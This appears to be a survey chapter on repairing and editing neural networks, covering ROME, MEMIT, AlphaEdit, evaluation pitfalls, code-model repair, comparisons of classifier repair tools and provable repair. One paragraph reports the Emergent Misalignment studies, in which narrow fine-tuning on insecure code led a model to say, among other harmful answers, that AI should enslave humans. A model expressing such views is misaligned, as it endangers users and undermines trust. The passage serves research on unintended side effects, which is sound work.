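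ROME writes one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, writes thousands together and spreads the change over several layers. Let K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and K₀ the keys of knowledge to preserve. MEMIT finds the update Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁ is the change that the new facts require. The new facts are no longer a hard constraint, so MEMIT balances fitting them against preserving the old ones. In the two-number example, with both terms weighted equally, it would make only about half of the required change for k\*.

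### AlphaEdit and the word "guarantee"

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, argue that editors usually settle this compromise in favour of the new facts, and that the damage to old ones builds up. Their method restricts the update to directions that the preserved keys do not use. It multiplies Δ by a projection matrix P for which PK₀ = 0, and then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀.

The edited matrix therefore gives exactly the old output for every key in K₀, however large Δ is.

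To build P, AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are directions in the space of keys. The eigenvalue of an eigenvector u is the sum of the squared components of the preserved keys along u, so if it is zero, no preserved key has any component in that direction. AlphaEdit takes the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero as the columns of a matrix Û and sets P = ÛÛᵀ. In the two-number example, if every sampled key lay along the first direction, P would keep only the second number of each key. The output for the key (1, 0) would stay exactly the same, and the output for (0, 1) would change as much as the output for k\*.

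Fang and colleagues state that the projection leaves the edited model's output unchanged when a user asks about preserved knowledge. Their equation is correct, but it shows only that the output of one matrix is unchanged for the keys in K₀ and their linear combinations. They estimate K₀ from 100,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts.

The guarantee for the matrix does not automatically extend to the whole network. If every token in a prompt produced a key within the span of the sampled keys, the matrix's outputs would all stay the same, and so would everything computed from them. But if one token's key lies outside the span, the matrix's output for that token can change, and attention can carry the change to other tokens. Even a sampled fact may then produce a key in the next edited layer that is not in that layer's sample.

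The implementation is also approximate. The number of sampled keys far exceeds the number of directions, so there may be no direction that all of them avoid. A footnote by Fang and colleagues explains that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, so they keep every direction with an eigenvalue of up to 0.01. With this cutoff, PK₀ is only close to zero, and the equation turns into a bound:

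‖ΔPK₀‖² ≤ 0.01 ‖ΔP‖².

This is still useful, but the permitted disturbance now grows with the size of the update, so it can increase as edits accumulate.

Earlier edits have weaker protection. AlphaEdit chooses Δ to minimise

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²,

where Kₚ holds the keys of facts edited before. The last term penalises changes to those facts but does not forbid them. The space left by the projection also has a limited number of directions. Once earlier edits have used them all, any further edit must disturb some of its predecessors.

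Of the guarantees set out earlier, AlphaEdit provides unchanged behaviour on listed inputs. These inputs are vectors entering one layer, and the cutoff makes the guarantee approximate. In its developers' own results, the neighbourhood score for LLaMA3, a model with 8 billion parameters, fell from 89.5% to 67.9% after 2,000 edits. This is consistent with the theorem, because the neighbours' keys may lie outside the sampled span. But many owners would want the edit to preserve other facts about Seattle.

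### Thousands of edits in a row

Disturbances too small to notice after one edit can add up. If each of 1,000 edits moved the output for a common key by 1% of a typical edit's size, in unrelated directions, the total shift would be about 32% of a typical edit's size. If the shifts were all in the same direction, the total would be ten times a typical edit's size.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 and then tested all of them. The table gives their results for LLaMA3. The last column comes from zsRE, a question-answering benchmark, where success requires the new answer to be the most probable.

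| Editor | CounterFact success | CounterFact paraphrases | CounterFact neighbours | zsRE success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% | 37.0% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 2.0% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% | 34.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% | 94.5% |

ROME scored about 50% on CounterFact, which is roughly what random guessing would score because the test compares only two answers. On zsRE, the edited model did far worse than the unedited one. The outcome also depends on the model. On GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, MEMIT still had 98.6% success on CounterFact and 94.9% on zsRE after 2,000 edits. AlphaEdit did better still, and on LLaMA3 it kept performance on six general language tasks roughly steady through 3,000 edits.

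Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the success, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores at 2,000 edits, then tested larger numbers of edits. At 5,000 edits, CounterFact success was at chance level (between 48% and 50%) in all four models they tested. At 10,000, it was still at chance level in two of them, but had risen to 69.4% for LLaMA3 and 97.8% for GPT-J.

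Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J really recovered. The reported standard errors are consistent with each test covering all the edits made up to that point. If each test did cover them, about 2,590 of the first 5,000 edits had failed at the halfway point, but only about 220 of the 10,000 had failed at the end. More than 2,300 failed edits would have had to start working again without anyone redoing them. A fault in one of the evaluations seems more likely to me than a recovery on that scale.

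General ability declined too. By 10,000 edits, LLaMA3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had dropped from about 0.6 to about 0.1. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models after only 2,000 edits. On Phi-3, CounterFact success rose only from 46.4% to 48.9%. On Gemma-2, CounterFact success reached 45.3%, and zsRE success fell from 10.9% to 0.4%. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Gemma-2 rescales the output of its feed-forward layers, whereas AlphaEdit assumes that a change to the matrix passes through unscaled. On Qwen2.5, however, the method reached 99.8% success and lost only four points on neighbours.

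In the same study, the edited models often produced incoherent text, although their probability-based scores matched the published ones. Part of the cause was a bug in the text-generation function, which also affected unedited models. Replacing the function appeared to fix the unedited models but not the edited ones, and the remaining cause is unknown.

### When the model writes its own answer

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether editing corrects mistakes that models actually make. They collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and, for each model, kept those it got wrong. They then applied six editors to three models, one edit at a time, each starting from the original weights. After editing, Llama-2-7b-chat answered 38.5% of these questions correctly on average, whereas earlier papers had reported about 96%.

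The new questions were not the main reason. Under the usual scoring, average success was about 96% on the new questions and on both older benchmarks. Under realistic scoring it fell to 39% on the new questions, 44% on zsRE and 56% on CounterFact. Yang and colleagues identify four differences between the two procedures:

- The usual test repeats the exact prompt from the edit, without the instructions that normally surround a question.
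- It uses teacher forcing, which means that it feeds the model the correct answer so far before asking for each next token.
- It cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer.
- It gives partial credit for each matching token.

Teacher forcing and the cut-off inflate the scores most because both use the correct answer, which is unavailable when a real user asks the question. If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right 90% of the time when the preceding tokens are correct, its usual score is 90%, but it writes the whole answer correctly only 59% of the time.

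The average was 38.5%, but results differed widely between editors. ROME fell from 95.5% to 58.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, and on Llama-3-8b it still corrected 69% of the errors. GRACE, which stores edits in an added memory and leaves the original weights unchanged, fell from 98.3% to 1.2%, mainly because the model gave the right answer and then continued with wrong information. Such an output gives its reader a false statement, though a strict judge might still be too harsh on it. Single edits with the better methods therefore correct many real mistakes, but average success fell to about 10% when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row.

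Newer work addresses some of these criticisms. *HoReN* (2026) presents an editor for long sequences of edits, which works by retrieving stored corrections. It avoids teacher forcing by scoring answers that the model generates from its own earlier tokens. However, scoring still stops at the length of the correct answer and gives credit token by token, so it would not penalise the kind of false continuation that ruined GRACE's results.

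A model may answer correctly after an edit without having learned the new fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that standard tests lack negative examples, in which the new answer would be wrong. For instance, after an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should not answer "Paris" when asked where the tower is not located. Tests with negation and fact-checking questions suggested that even leading editing methods often rely on shortcuts that link a subject to a target word. An engineer can include such prompts in a test set, but only a sample of them.

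### Damage that the usual scores miss

All three editing scores measure answers to particular prompts, so they can miss a change in how a model arrives at its answers, such as how much it relies on a document over the knowledge stored in its weights. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tested this on unedited facts. In its clearest case, 1,000 edits left the MMLU score unchanged, but the model's error in judging when to trust a document was about twenty times as large as after a random weight change of the same size. A company that connects an edited model to a search tool could easily miss this damage, because both the edits and the general benchmark would look fine.

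Ordinary fine-tuning can alter unrelated behaviour even more visibly. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced similar behaviour with a rank-one change to a single matrix, the same kind of change that ROME makes. These results show that a narrow change can alter answers to questions that nobody would think to put in a preservation set. They don't show that repairs tend to have this effect, because the training examples were harmful and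 repair data is usually benign.

### Repairing toxic behaviour

When a repair targets a general tendency instead of a fact, the engineer has to choose which examples to train on. In *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair*, Li and Wang (2025) tried to make four language models less toxic, using five repair methods and several ways of choosing half of the training examples. They used an automatic toxicity classifier to score the models' continuations of 50 provocative prompts. To check for damage, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better.

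Their own selection method, SAPS, groups similar examples into clusters and picks those farthest from each cluster's centre, whereas DeepRepair, the image-repair tool described earlier, favours examples near the centre. In GPT-2 XL, continued training on all the examples lowered toxicity from 44.8% to 12.8% but raised perplexity on one benchmark from 28.8 to 44.3. Training on the half that SAPS chose gave a toxicity of 11.3% and a perplexity of 37.8, while training on a random half gave 26.9% and 38.5.

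Li and Wang conclude that SAPS gives the best overall balance, but their evidence is weaker than that suggests. The standard deviation of toxicity between runs was 9.6 points for SAPS in this test, so its small advantage over the full data could easily be chance. A simpler method that spreads the chosen examples widely did slightly better, at 10.8%. The results also did not carry over reliably to other models. On GPT-Neo, with a repair method that penalises changes to predictions on unrelated text, the full data lowered toxicity from 39.7% to 32.0%. Every selected half of the data, including those chosen by both versions of SAPS, raised average toxicity slightly, to between 41.1% and 44.0%.

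More elaborate ways of selecting examples did not reliably help either. In one case, a method that balances easy and difficult examples took over 13,000 seconds to select them, while repair with all the data took about 4,500. Random selection took a tenth of a second and worked well on Pythia, the largest of the four models. An engineer who wants to train on fewer examples probably has to test the selection on the model being repaired.

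### Repairing code models

Program code gives repair a clearer standard of success, because the engineer can run it. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, repair models that write calls to outdated software libraries. For each failure, their method, ASTRA, receives a description of the changed library function, a programming task and a correct solution. It then works as follows:

1. Feed the model the correct solution under four wordings of the request. Record each token whose score does not lead its strongest competitor by at least 5.
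2. Select neurons in the late feed-forward layers that contribute most to these score differences. In the tests, this was less than 1% of all feed-forward neurons.
3. Solve a small system of linear equations for changes to those neurons' output weights that would bring every lead up to 5 at once.
4. Check the tokens again, and repeat for up to ten rounds if any still fall short.

The equations have an exact solution (apart from a small term added for numerical stability), but they describe only the direct path from the changed neurons to the output. Later layers also react to the change, so ASTRA has to check the result and repeat. ASTRA solves for all tokens together. When Gu and colleagues instead corrected the tokens one after another, the success rate fell by 34 points because each correction disturbed earlier ones.

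ASTRA was tested on three models, using 622 Python tasks and 708 Rust tasks. On average, the unrepaired models wrote programs that passed all the tests in 20.1% of cases. ASTRA raised this to 66.7%, compared with 48.4% for the best earlier method and about 39% for AlphaEdit. A repair took 2.7 seconds. The gains held when the request was worded unlike any used in the repair.

However, the test used the same task that ASTRA had repaired, reworded and without the description of the change. The scores therefore measure efficacy under paraphrase. They don't show how often the repaired model would use the new function correctly in a different program, which is what most developers would want from such a repair.

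The experiments also cast doubt on fault localisation. Gu and colleagues compared the neurons that contributed most to a failure with those that an unrestricted version of their patch would change most. Of all the neurons in the two groups combined, on average only 15% to 20% were in both. Changing many different sets of neurons can correct the same error, so how much a neuron contributes to an error is a poor guide to whether changing it is the best way to correct that error.

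To measure side effects, Gu and colleagues repaired one general programming problem at a time and checked 32 others. A measure of similarity to the reference solutions fell by 0.1% and 2.0% in the two larger models and by 4.1% in the smallest. This check used teacher forcing, so it may understate the errors the repaired models would make when writing whole programs. Each repair started from the original weights, so the test did not measure the effect of many successive repairs. Gu and colleagues recommend a regression check before accepting a patch.

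## What side-by-side tests found about fixes and breakage

Most results so far come from a method's own developers, who also chose the networks, the data and the competing tools. Zhang and Chan, for example, first tested Apricot only on CIFAR-10. GenMuNN makes random changes to weights and keeps the best variants, and its developers tested it only on handwritten digits. Such results give a network's owner little help in choosing between the two.

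For *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (2025), You, Wang and colleagues interviewed 22 developers about how they test networks that keep changing. A later comparison of repair tools, with three of the same authors, uses these interviews to explain why companies don't adopt the tools. According to You and colleagues, practitioners doubt the published results because each tool was tested on its own datasets, and sometimes improperly. They also fear that a tool will correct some errors but reduce robustness or fairness, or break answers that used to be right. Twenty-two interviews can't establish how common these worries are, but *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) similarly states that companies that need high reliability must keep regressions as few as possible.

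In the largest comparison so far, You et al. catalogued 36 methods and ran 16 of them on five image classifiers, which ranged from an 8-layer network for handwritten digits to a 249-layer network for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They dropped one method because of its age and 19 because they could not reproduce or adapt them. All 16 tested methods were built for image classification, and the comparison does not cover other kinds of networks, such as language models or the control networks used for aircraft collision avoidance.

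### Separate data for repair, selection and testing

You et al. gave each network three sets of images besides its training data. The tools used the repair set to learn what to correct. The validation set was used to choose which of several repaired networks to keep, and the test set was used to measure the result. For most networks, the researchers made the repair and test sets by splitting the original test set in half.

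If the repair and test sets overlap, a tool can score well by memorising. A program that stored every misclassified image with its correct label would have 100% efficacy but correct no other errors. DeepRepair's original test, described earlier, allowed a similar overlap.

Choosing the best network on the test set also inflates results, as the example of 660 repair runs showed. Suppose 20 repaired networks each fix about 50 answers and break about 50 on a test set of 5,000 images. If they vary independently, the best will seem to gain about 19 correct answers, or 0.4 percentage points, by chance. The best category of tools in this comparison raised accuracy by only 0.17% on average, so choosing on the test set could easily produce a larger apparent gain than the tools do.

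The design's one weak spot is its ImageNet validation images, which You et al. took from the training data because ImageNet has no official labelled test set. The network was pre-trained and had presumably seen these images, so they are a poor guide to which repair works best on new ones. The final test images were separate.

### How many errors the tools fixed and how many they caused

Model-level tools, which adjust the whole network, fixed the most errors on average and also broke the most answers.

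| Category | Average repair rate | Average negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Neuron-level | 7.32% | 1.72% |
| Layer-level | 5.99% | 0.94% |

As noted earlier, these repair rates must be shares of the original errors, although the printed formula divides by all test images. A sum confirms this:

new accuracy = old accuracy + error rate × repair rate − negative flip rate.

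The digit network started at 97.90% accuracy. Apricot had a repair rate of 73.97% and a negative flip rate of 0.39%. These rates give a final accuracy of 97.90 + 2.10 × 0.7397 − 0.39 = 99.06%, which matches the results table.

The two columns therefore have different denominators. The five original networks averaged about 82% accuracy. At that accuracy, the average rates would mean roughly 26 fixes and 19 breakages per 1,000 images for model-level tools, 13 and 17 for neuron-level tools, and 11 and 9 for layer-level tools.

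The average repair rate for model-level tools may be too low, because the method of averaging that reproduces the other two figures gives 17.8% for this category. However, the averages leave out five cases in which a model-level tool lowered accuracy by more than 10%, which You and colleagues classed as corrupted. Editable training, for example, corrupted three of the five networks, so its average reflects only the other two. The layer-level average is based on six results and would fall from 6.0% to 2.2% without the face dataset, where only one layer-level tool ran.

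Individual results are more informative. The next table shows some of them, restated as counts per 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10S is a version of CIFAR-10 that mixes colour and greyscale pictures. INNER is a neuron-level tool that pushes the internal features of misclassified images towards those of correctly classified ones.

| Tool | Images | Repair rate | Errors fixed | Correct answers broken |
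|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot | digits | 74.0% | 155 | 39 |
| Apricot | CIFAR-10 | 36.9% | 509 | 537 |
| HUDD | CIFAR-10 | 36.5% | 503 | 477 |
| HUDD | CIFAR-10S | 28.6% | 987 | 659 |
| Editable training | CIFAR-10S | 36.5% | 1,257 | 1,245 |
| FSGMix | ImageNet | 13.0% | 367 | 351 |
| I-REPAIR | faces | 29.5% | 285 | 575 |
| INNER | CIFAR-10S | 13.3% | 457 | 960 |
| Arachne | CIFAR-10 | 5.4% | 75 | 75 |
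| VeRe | CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 7 | 6 |

Outside the digit tests, most of these tools broke about as many answers as they fixed, or more. The clearest case is editable training, which fixed 36.49% of the errors but broke 19% of the answers that had been right, a negative flip rate of about 12.4% of all answers. Because the original network was right only two thirds of the time, the fixes and breakages nearly cancelled, and accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. An owner who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the repair had done nothing, although a quarter of the answers had switched between right and wrong.

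The tools fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy in only 11 of the study's 63 cases, where a case is one tool on one dataset, although the results table appears to contain 12. Seven of those 12 were on handwritten digits, where the test set had 105 errors, so fixing six was enough to qualify. Accuracy fell in 33 of the 63 cases. Requiring no loss of accuracy is a lenient standard, because HUDD meets it on CIFAR-10 despite breaking nearly 5% of all answers.

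Only three tools, FSGMix, GenMuNN and VeRe, never lowered accuracy on any dataset. GenMuNN fixed no errors on four of its five datasets. VeRe ran on only one dataset, where it fixed about four of 689 errors. Only FSGMix had useful results, though it fixed less than 3% of errors on three of the five datasets.

These repair rates are much lower than many reported in the tools' own papers, partly because this test is harder. Arachne removed 71% of cat-and-dog confusions when Sohn and colleagues targeted only those, but here it had to reduce errors of every kind. DeepRepair and CARE were also used outside their original purposes. The results suggest that none of the 16 tools is a reliable way to improve a classifier in general, though they don't show that these tools fail at their original tasks.

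The methods varied as widely in speed as in effectiveness. On CIFAR-10, Apricot needed more than nine days because it trains 20 submodels. HUDD achieved almost the same repair rate in under seven hours, and Arachne finished in 19 minutes. Editable training took over 13 days on CIFAR-10S.

### Robustness and fairness

A repair can leave a correct answer in place and still make it easier to overturn. You and colleagues measured this with adversarial attacks, which search for a tiny alteration of each image that changes its label. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed. (Their formula again divides by all test images, but rates on CIFAR-10S reach 85% in networks that get only about 65% right, so they must have counted only images that the network first classified correctly, or some similar subset.)

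Apricot cut the attack success rate by about 70% on digits, to 23%, and by 68% on CIFAR-10, to 21%, but raised it to 92% on faces. Editable training did best on digits, at 16%, though its results varied by nine points between runs. HUDD made attacks easier on every dataset, though only barely on ImageNet. After repair with INNER, attacks on the digit network succeeded 99.7% of the time, but an engineer who checked only ordinary test images would not have noticed, because accuracy fell by little more than a point, to 96.6%.

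These attacks come closer to measuring worst-case behaviour than ordinary test images do, because the attacker searches for inputs that the network gets wrong. But a failed attack means only that one search, within one limit on the size of the alteration, found no such input. A stronger search might succeed, so a low attack success rate does not prove robustness.

You and colleagues measured fairness by comparing how often the network gave a favourable label to people of different races. They calculated the gap separately for people who should receive the label and people who should not, then averaged the two. On the face dataset, INNER reduced the average gap by 34%, from about 2.0 percentage points to 1.3. The layer-level tool 3M-DNN, which uses a verifier to look for small changes to part of a network, increased it by 44%, to 2.9 points. Both changes were smaller than one percentage point,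 on a test set of fewer than 2,000 faces.

CIFAR-10S has a much larger gap, between colour and colourless pictures. INNER narrowed it from 0.319 to 0.293, but accuracy fell by five points. You et al. conclude that repair generally has little effect on fairness. That seems right for these two datasets, but two is a small sample, and HUDD had opposite effects on them, narrowing the gap by 24% on faces and widening it by 7% on CIFAR-10S.

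### Larger networks

In the ImageNet tests, Apricot, editable training and HybridRepair (a tool that picks new images for people to label) corrupted the network. 3M-DNN ran out of memory. Arachne fixed 0.3% of the errors, and CARE and GenMuNN fixed none. FSGMix and DeepRepair, which fine-tune on altered training images, fixed 13.0% and 4.9% and slightly improved accuracy. INNER fixed 8.9% but lowered accuracy by about two points.

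You et al. infer that current tools suit small models better. This is plausible, but each dataset had its own network, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effects of the task and the starting accuracy. For instance, Apricot fixed a larger share of errors in the 42-layer CIFAR-10 network than in the 11-layer face network.

In an earlier and smaller comparison, Song and colleagues repaired networks of 18, 34 and 50 layers on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

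| Tool | Dataset | 18 layers | 34 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot | CIFAR-10 | −2.65 | −0.38 | −3.40 |
| DeepRepair | CIFAR-10 | +0.50 | −1.27 | −4.14 |
| Apricot | CIFAR-100 | +9.02 | +13.74 | +11.15 |
| DeepRepair | CIFAR-100 | +10.91 | +21.42 | +20.32 |

Depth had no consistent effect, but starting accuracy mattered a lot. The CIFAR-10 networks were already 91% to 94% accurate, and repair mostly made them worse. The CIFAR-100 networks improved, but they started at 44% to 47%, well below what such networks usually reach with full training, so much of their gain may simply come from more training.

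The same test showed a tradeoff between accuracy and satisfying logical constraints. A third tool, DL2, trains a network to satisfy such constraints. Here the constraint was that the probability of each group of related classes be either very high or very low. On the 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, DL2 raised the share of predictions that met the constraint by 9.3 points but lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. DeepRepair raised accuracy by half a point but lowered the share that met the constraint by 9.5 points.

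The advice from the two comparisons seems to conflict. Song and colleagues suggest trying direct weight modification first and retraining second, while You and colleagues recommend model-level tools for correcting many errors. Part of the disagreement is only about names, because they classify Apricot differently.

### Random search as a baseline

Neither comparison includes plain fine-tuning or random search as a baseline, so we can't tell from them how much of a tool's effect comes from its particular idea. A benchmark for a related problem shows why such baselines are useful.

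*Repairing DNN Architecture* deals with mistakes in the program that defines and trains a network, such as a wrong learning rate or a missing activation function. A repair tool changes these settings and usually trains a new network from scratch. The benchmark has 30 faulty programs, nine from Stack Overflow questions and 21 with a planted fault. The paper compares AutoTrainer, which checks for signs of bad training and applies standard fixes, with HEBO and BOHB, which use the results of earlier trials to predict which settings to try next. The baseline picks settings at random and keeps the best result. Half of the test data was used to guide the searches and the other half to measure the outcome.

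The score is the share of the possible improvement that a tool achieved:

(repaired − faulty) / (correct − faulty).

One planted fault cut a digit classifier's accuracy from 99% to 11%. Random search raised it to 43% on average, recovering (43 − 11) / (99 − 11) = 0.36 of the lost accuracy, while AutoTrainer recovered all of it, scoring 1. Over all the faults, with a time limit of 20 times the original training time, the median scores were 0.55 for random search, 0.55 for HEBO, 0.45 for BOHB and 0.18 for AutoTrainer. On this measure, random search matched or beat every dedicated tool, although AutoTrainer did better on the few faults its remedies covered. The searches changed 80% to 90% of the settings, while the correct repairs changed far fewer.

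All four methods failed on two of the three faults in the larger CIFAR-10 program, which has 27 settings to choose. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) extended the benchmark in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* and gave the faulty programs to three GPT models, which are now several generations old. These models significantly improved 28 of the 30 programs, including all three CIFAR-10 ones, without any search. GPT-4 had a median score of 1.0.

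The GPT repairs seem to rely more on knowledge of good settings than on diagnosis. All seven planted faults in a news classifier led to the same repaired accuracy, 81%, and on planted faults the GPT repairs contained on average only 18% of the changes that would have undone the fault. That is fine for a developer who just wants a working network, but it is a poor substitute for repair if the owner needs to keep the old answers, because nothing makes a network trained from scratch preserve them. These benchmarks measured overall performance and did not count regressions.

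### Combining the old network with the new one

If a repair breaks some answers, the owner can keep the old network and use both. You et al. tried five ways of combining the two. Soft voting averages the networks' probabilities for each class. Hard voting takes the most common label, but two networks that disagree always tie, so the more confident network's label is used. The other three methods first adjust for how reliable each network's confidence is, for instance by adding noise to the input and measuring how much the prediction changes.

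Suppose the old network gives the correct label "stop sign" a probability of 0.9 and the repaired one gives it only 0.3. Soft voting averages these to 0.6, which prevents the regression. But averaging can also undo a repair. SqueezeNet labeled a fox squirrel a sea lion with 99% confidence, and a repaired network would need to give "fox squirrel" a probability above 98% to outvote it. Averaging works well when the old network has high confidence in its correct answers and low confidence in its mistakes, but owners often most want to fix the confident mistakes.

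In You and colleagues' example, Apricot applied to a face dataset, combining the networks reduced regressions, unfairness and vulnerability to attack while keeping accuracy fairly high. They report similar trends for four other pairs of tool and dataset, and rightly describe the approach as treating symptoms. It requires running two networks for every input, and a vote between two untrustworthy answers can still be wrong.

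### The few tools that use solvers or verifiers

The comparison provides little evidence about provable repair. The two layer-level tools, 3M-DNN and REASSURE, both rely on formal methods, but 3M-DNN fixed no errors on digits or CIFAR-10. On faces, it fixed 167 errors per 10,000 images but broke 324 correct answers, even though it searches for the smallest change.

REASSURE, Fu and Li's tool, patches the linear regions that contain known errors. It ran on only two of the five networks because it needs at least three fully connected layers in a row. It took 13 seconds on digits and about four minutes on CIFAR-10, and fixed 6.7% and 4.2% (29 of 689) of the test errors. The published figures disagree about how many correct answers it broke. On CIFAR-10, the negative flip rate of 0.12% implies six, but the reported fall in accuracy from 86.22% to 85.76%, combined with the 29 fixes, implies about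 52. The recommendation by You and colleagues to use layer-level tools such as REASSURE where existing correct answers must be preserved depends partly on the lower figure.

REASSURE's guarantee covers the errors in the repair set and the regions around them, so a low repair rate here does not contradict it. The test images were different errors, mostly in other regions, so the comparison measured how far the repairs generalised. It did not check the guaranteed property, because it reports no tool's efficacy on the repair set. The catalogue of 36 includes both Sotoudeh and Thakur's method and APRNN, a later provable method that keeps the network's architecture unchanged, but neither was among the 16 that ran.

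## Repairs proved correct on chosen inputs

The side-by-side tests left out most of the methods that guarantee correct answers on a list of inputs. These methods express repair as a mathematical problem and pass it to a solver, which either returns new weights that meet every requirement or reports that no allowed change would. The main obstacle is coupling, the double role of weights that makes an inner layer hard to repair exactly, and each method handles it differently.

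### Searching for weights with a verifier

A verifier normally takes a fixed network and searches for an input that violates a property. Goldberger and colleagues fix the input instead and search for weights. Their example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two output scores:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

s₁ = h₁ − h₂, s₂ = h₂ − h₁

At the input (3, 4), the hidden neurons output 0 and 2, the scores are −2 and 2, and the network chooses label 2. Suppose the right answer is label 1, and the engineer may change only the four weights that feed the hidden neurons. If w₁ to w₄ are the changes, then

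h₁ = ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5), h₂ = ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2).

These formulas describe another small ReLU network, whose inputs are the weight changes. A verifier can therefore search for changes between −δ and δ that make s₁ at least as large as s₂. Repeating the search with larger and smaller values of δ finds the smallest sufficient change to any desired precision.

In this example the smallest δ is 2/7, which switches off h₂ and leaves both scores tied at zero. For label 1 to win outright, δ must exceed 5/7. The smallest repairs tend to only just satisfy the specification, so an engineer who wants a clear win must include a margin in it.

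The method handles few inputs at a time. Each additional input adds another copy of the network to the verifier's problem, and solving time can grow exponentially with the problem's size. Goldberger and colleagues tested it on a small digit classifier and stopped at five watermarks when they minimised the total weight change, even though they changed only the output layer. When they minimised the largest single change, they could use a linear program and relabel all 100 watermarks at once. Accuracy on ordinary digits then fell to 5%, which is worse than guessing. With five watermarks, it averaged 59%.

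Goldberger and colleagues also used the method in a loop to repair an aircraft collision-avoidance network. The verifier looked for an input that violated the safety property, the repair step corrected all the violations found so far, and the verifier checked again. The first two repairs each changed a single weight, and the third changed two. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the result as three repaired points after a few days. That description is a little unfair, because the verifier was checking the property over the whole input range when Goldberger and colleagues stopped the run, so the elapsed time doesn't measure how long it takes to repair three points.

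### Two copies of the weights

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the search by giving the network two copies of its weights. The activation copy decides which neurons are on, and the value copy computes the answer. For each input, their decoupled network works as follows:

1. Run the activation copy as an ordinary network and record which neurons are on.
2. Run the value copy on the same input. Each neuron passes on its sum unchanged if its counterpart in the activation copy was on, and outputs zero if its counterpart was off. The sign of its own sum makes no difference.
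3. Return the output of the value copy.

The two copies start out identical, so the decoupled network initially gives the same outputs as the original. The repair then changes only the value copy.

This makes the output a linear function of the weights in any one layer. Leaving out biases, a ReLU network with three layers computes

N(x) = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁ x.

D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. In an ordinary network, a change to W₂ can alter D₂. In a decoupled network, D₁ and D₂ come from the activation copy, so they stay constant for a given x. If the repair adds a matrix Δ to W₂ in the value copy, the output becomes

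N′(x) = W₃ D₂ (W₂ + Δ) D₁ W₁ x = N(x) + W₃ D₂ Δ D₁ W₁ x.

Everything that multiplies Δ is known, so the output is linear in Δ. If the repair also added an unknown matrix Γ to W₁, the output would contain the product Δ D₁ Γ and would no longer be linear in the unknowns. The method therefore repairs one layer at a time.

With the entries of Δ written as one long list, the added term is JₓΔ. The matrix Jₓ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to that layer's weights, which ordinary training software can compute. If the specification for x is a set of linear inequalities, Aₓ N′(x) ≤ bₓ, the repair problem is

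minimise the size of Δ

subject to Aₓ (N(x) + JₓΔ) ≤ bₓ for every x in the repair set.

Finding the smallest change that satisfies the inequalities is a linear program when size means the largest single change or the total change. It has one unknown per weight in the layer and one constraint per inequality. Requiring the right label out of nine takes eight inequalities per image, so 752 images give 6,016 constraints. Solvers handle linear programs in polynomial time, whereas Goldberger and colleagues' search can take exponential time for an inner layer.

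The same idea works for smooth activation functions such as tanh. Each neuron in the value copy replaces tanh with its tangent line at the counterpart neuron's sum. For example, if that sum is −1, tanh gives −0.76 and the tangent has a slope of 0.42. When a repair raises the value neuron's sum to −0.5, the neuron outputs about −0.55, whereas tanh would give −0.46. The repaired network differs from an ordinary tanh network, but its output is still exactly linear in Δ.

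### What the linear program proves

Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that any repair the program returns meets every requirement on the list, and that no smaller change to that layer would. They also prove that if the program has no solution, no change to that layer can meet every requirement. The proof is short because N(x) + JₓΔ is the exact output of the repaired network, so the program's solutions are the same as the possible repairs.

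The claims about the smallest change and about impossibility cover only decoupled repairs. An ordinary repair of the same layer may exist when the program has no solution. Take the one-input network from earlier,

y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(wx − 1) with w = 1,

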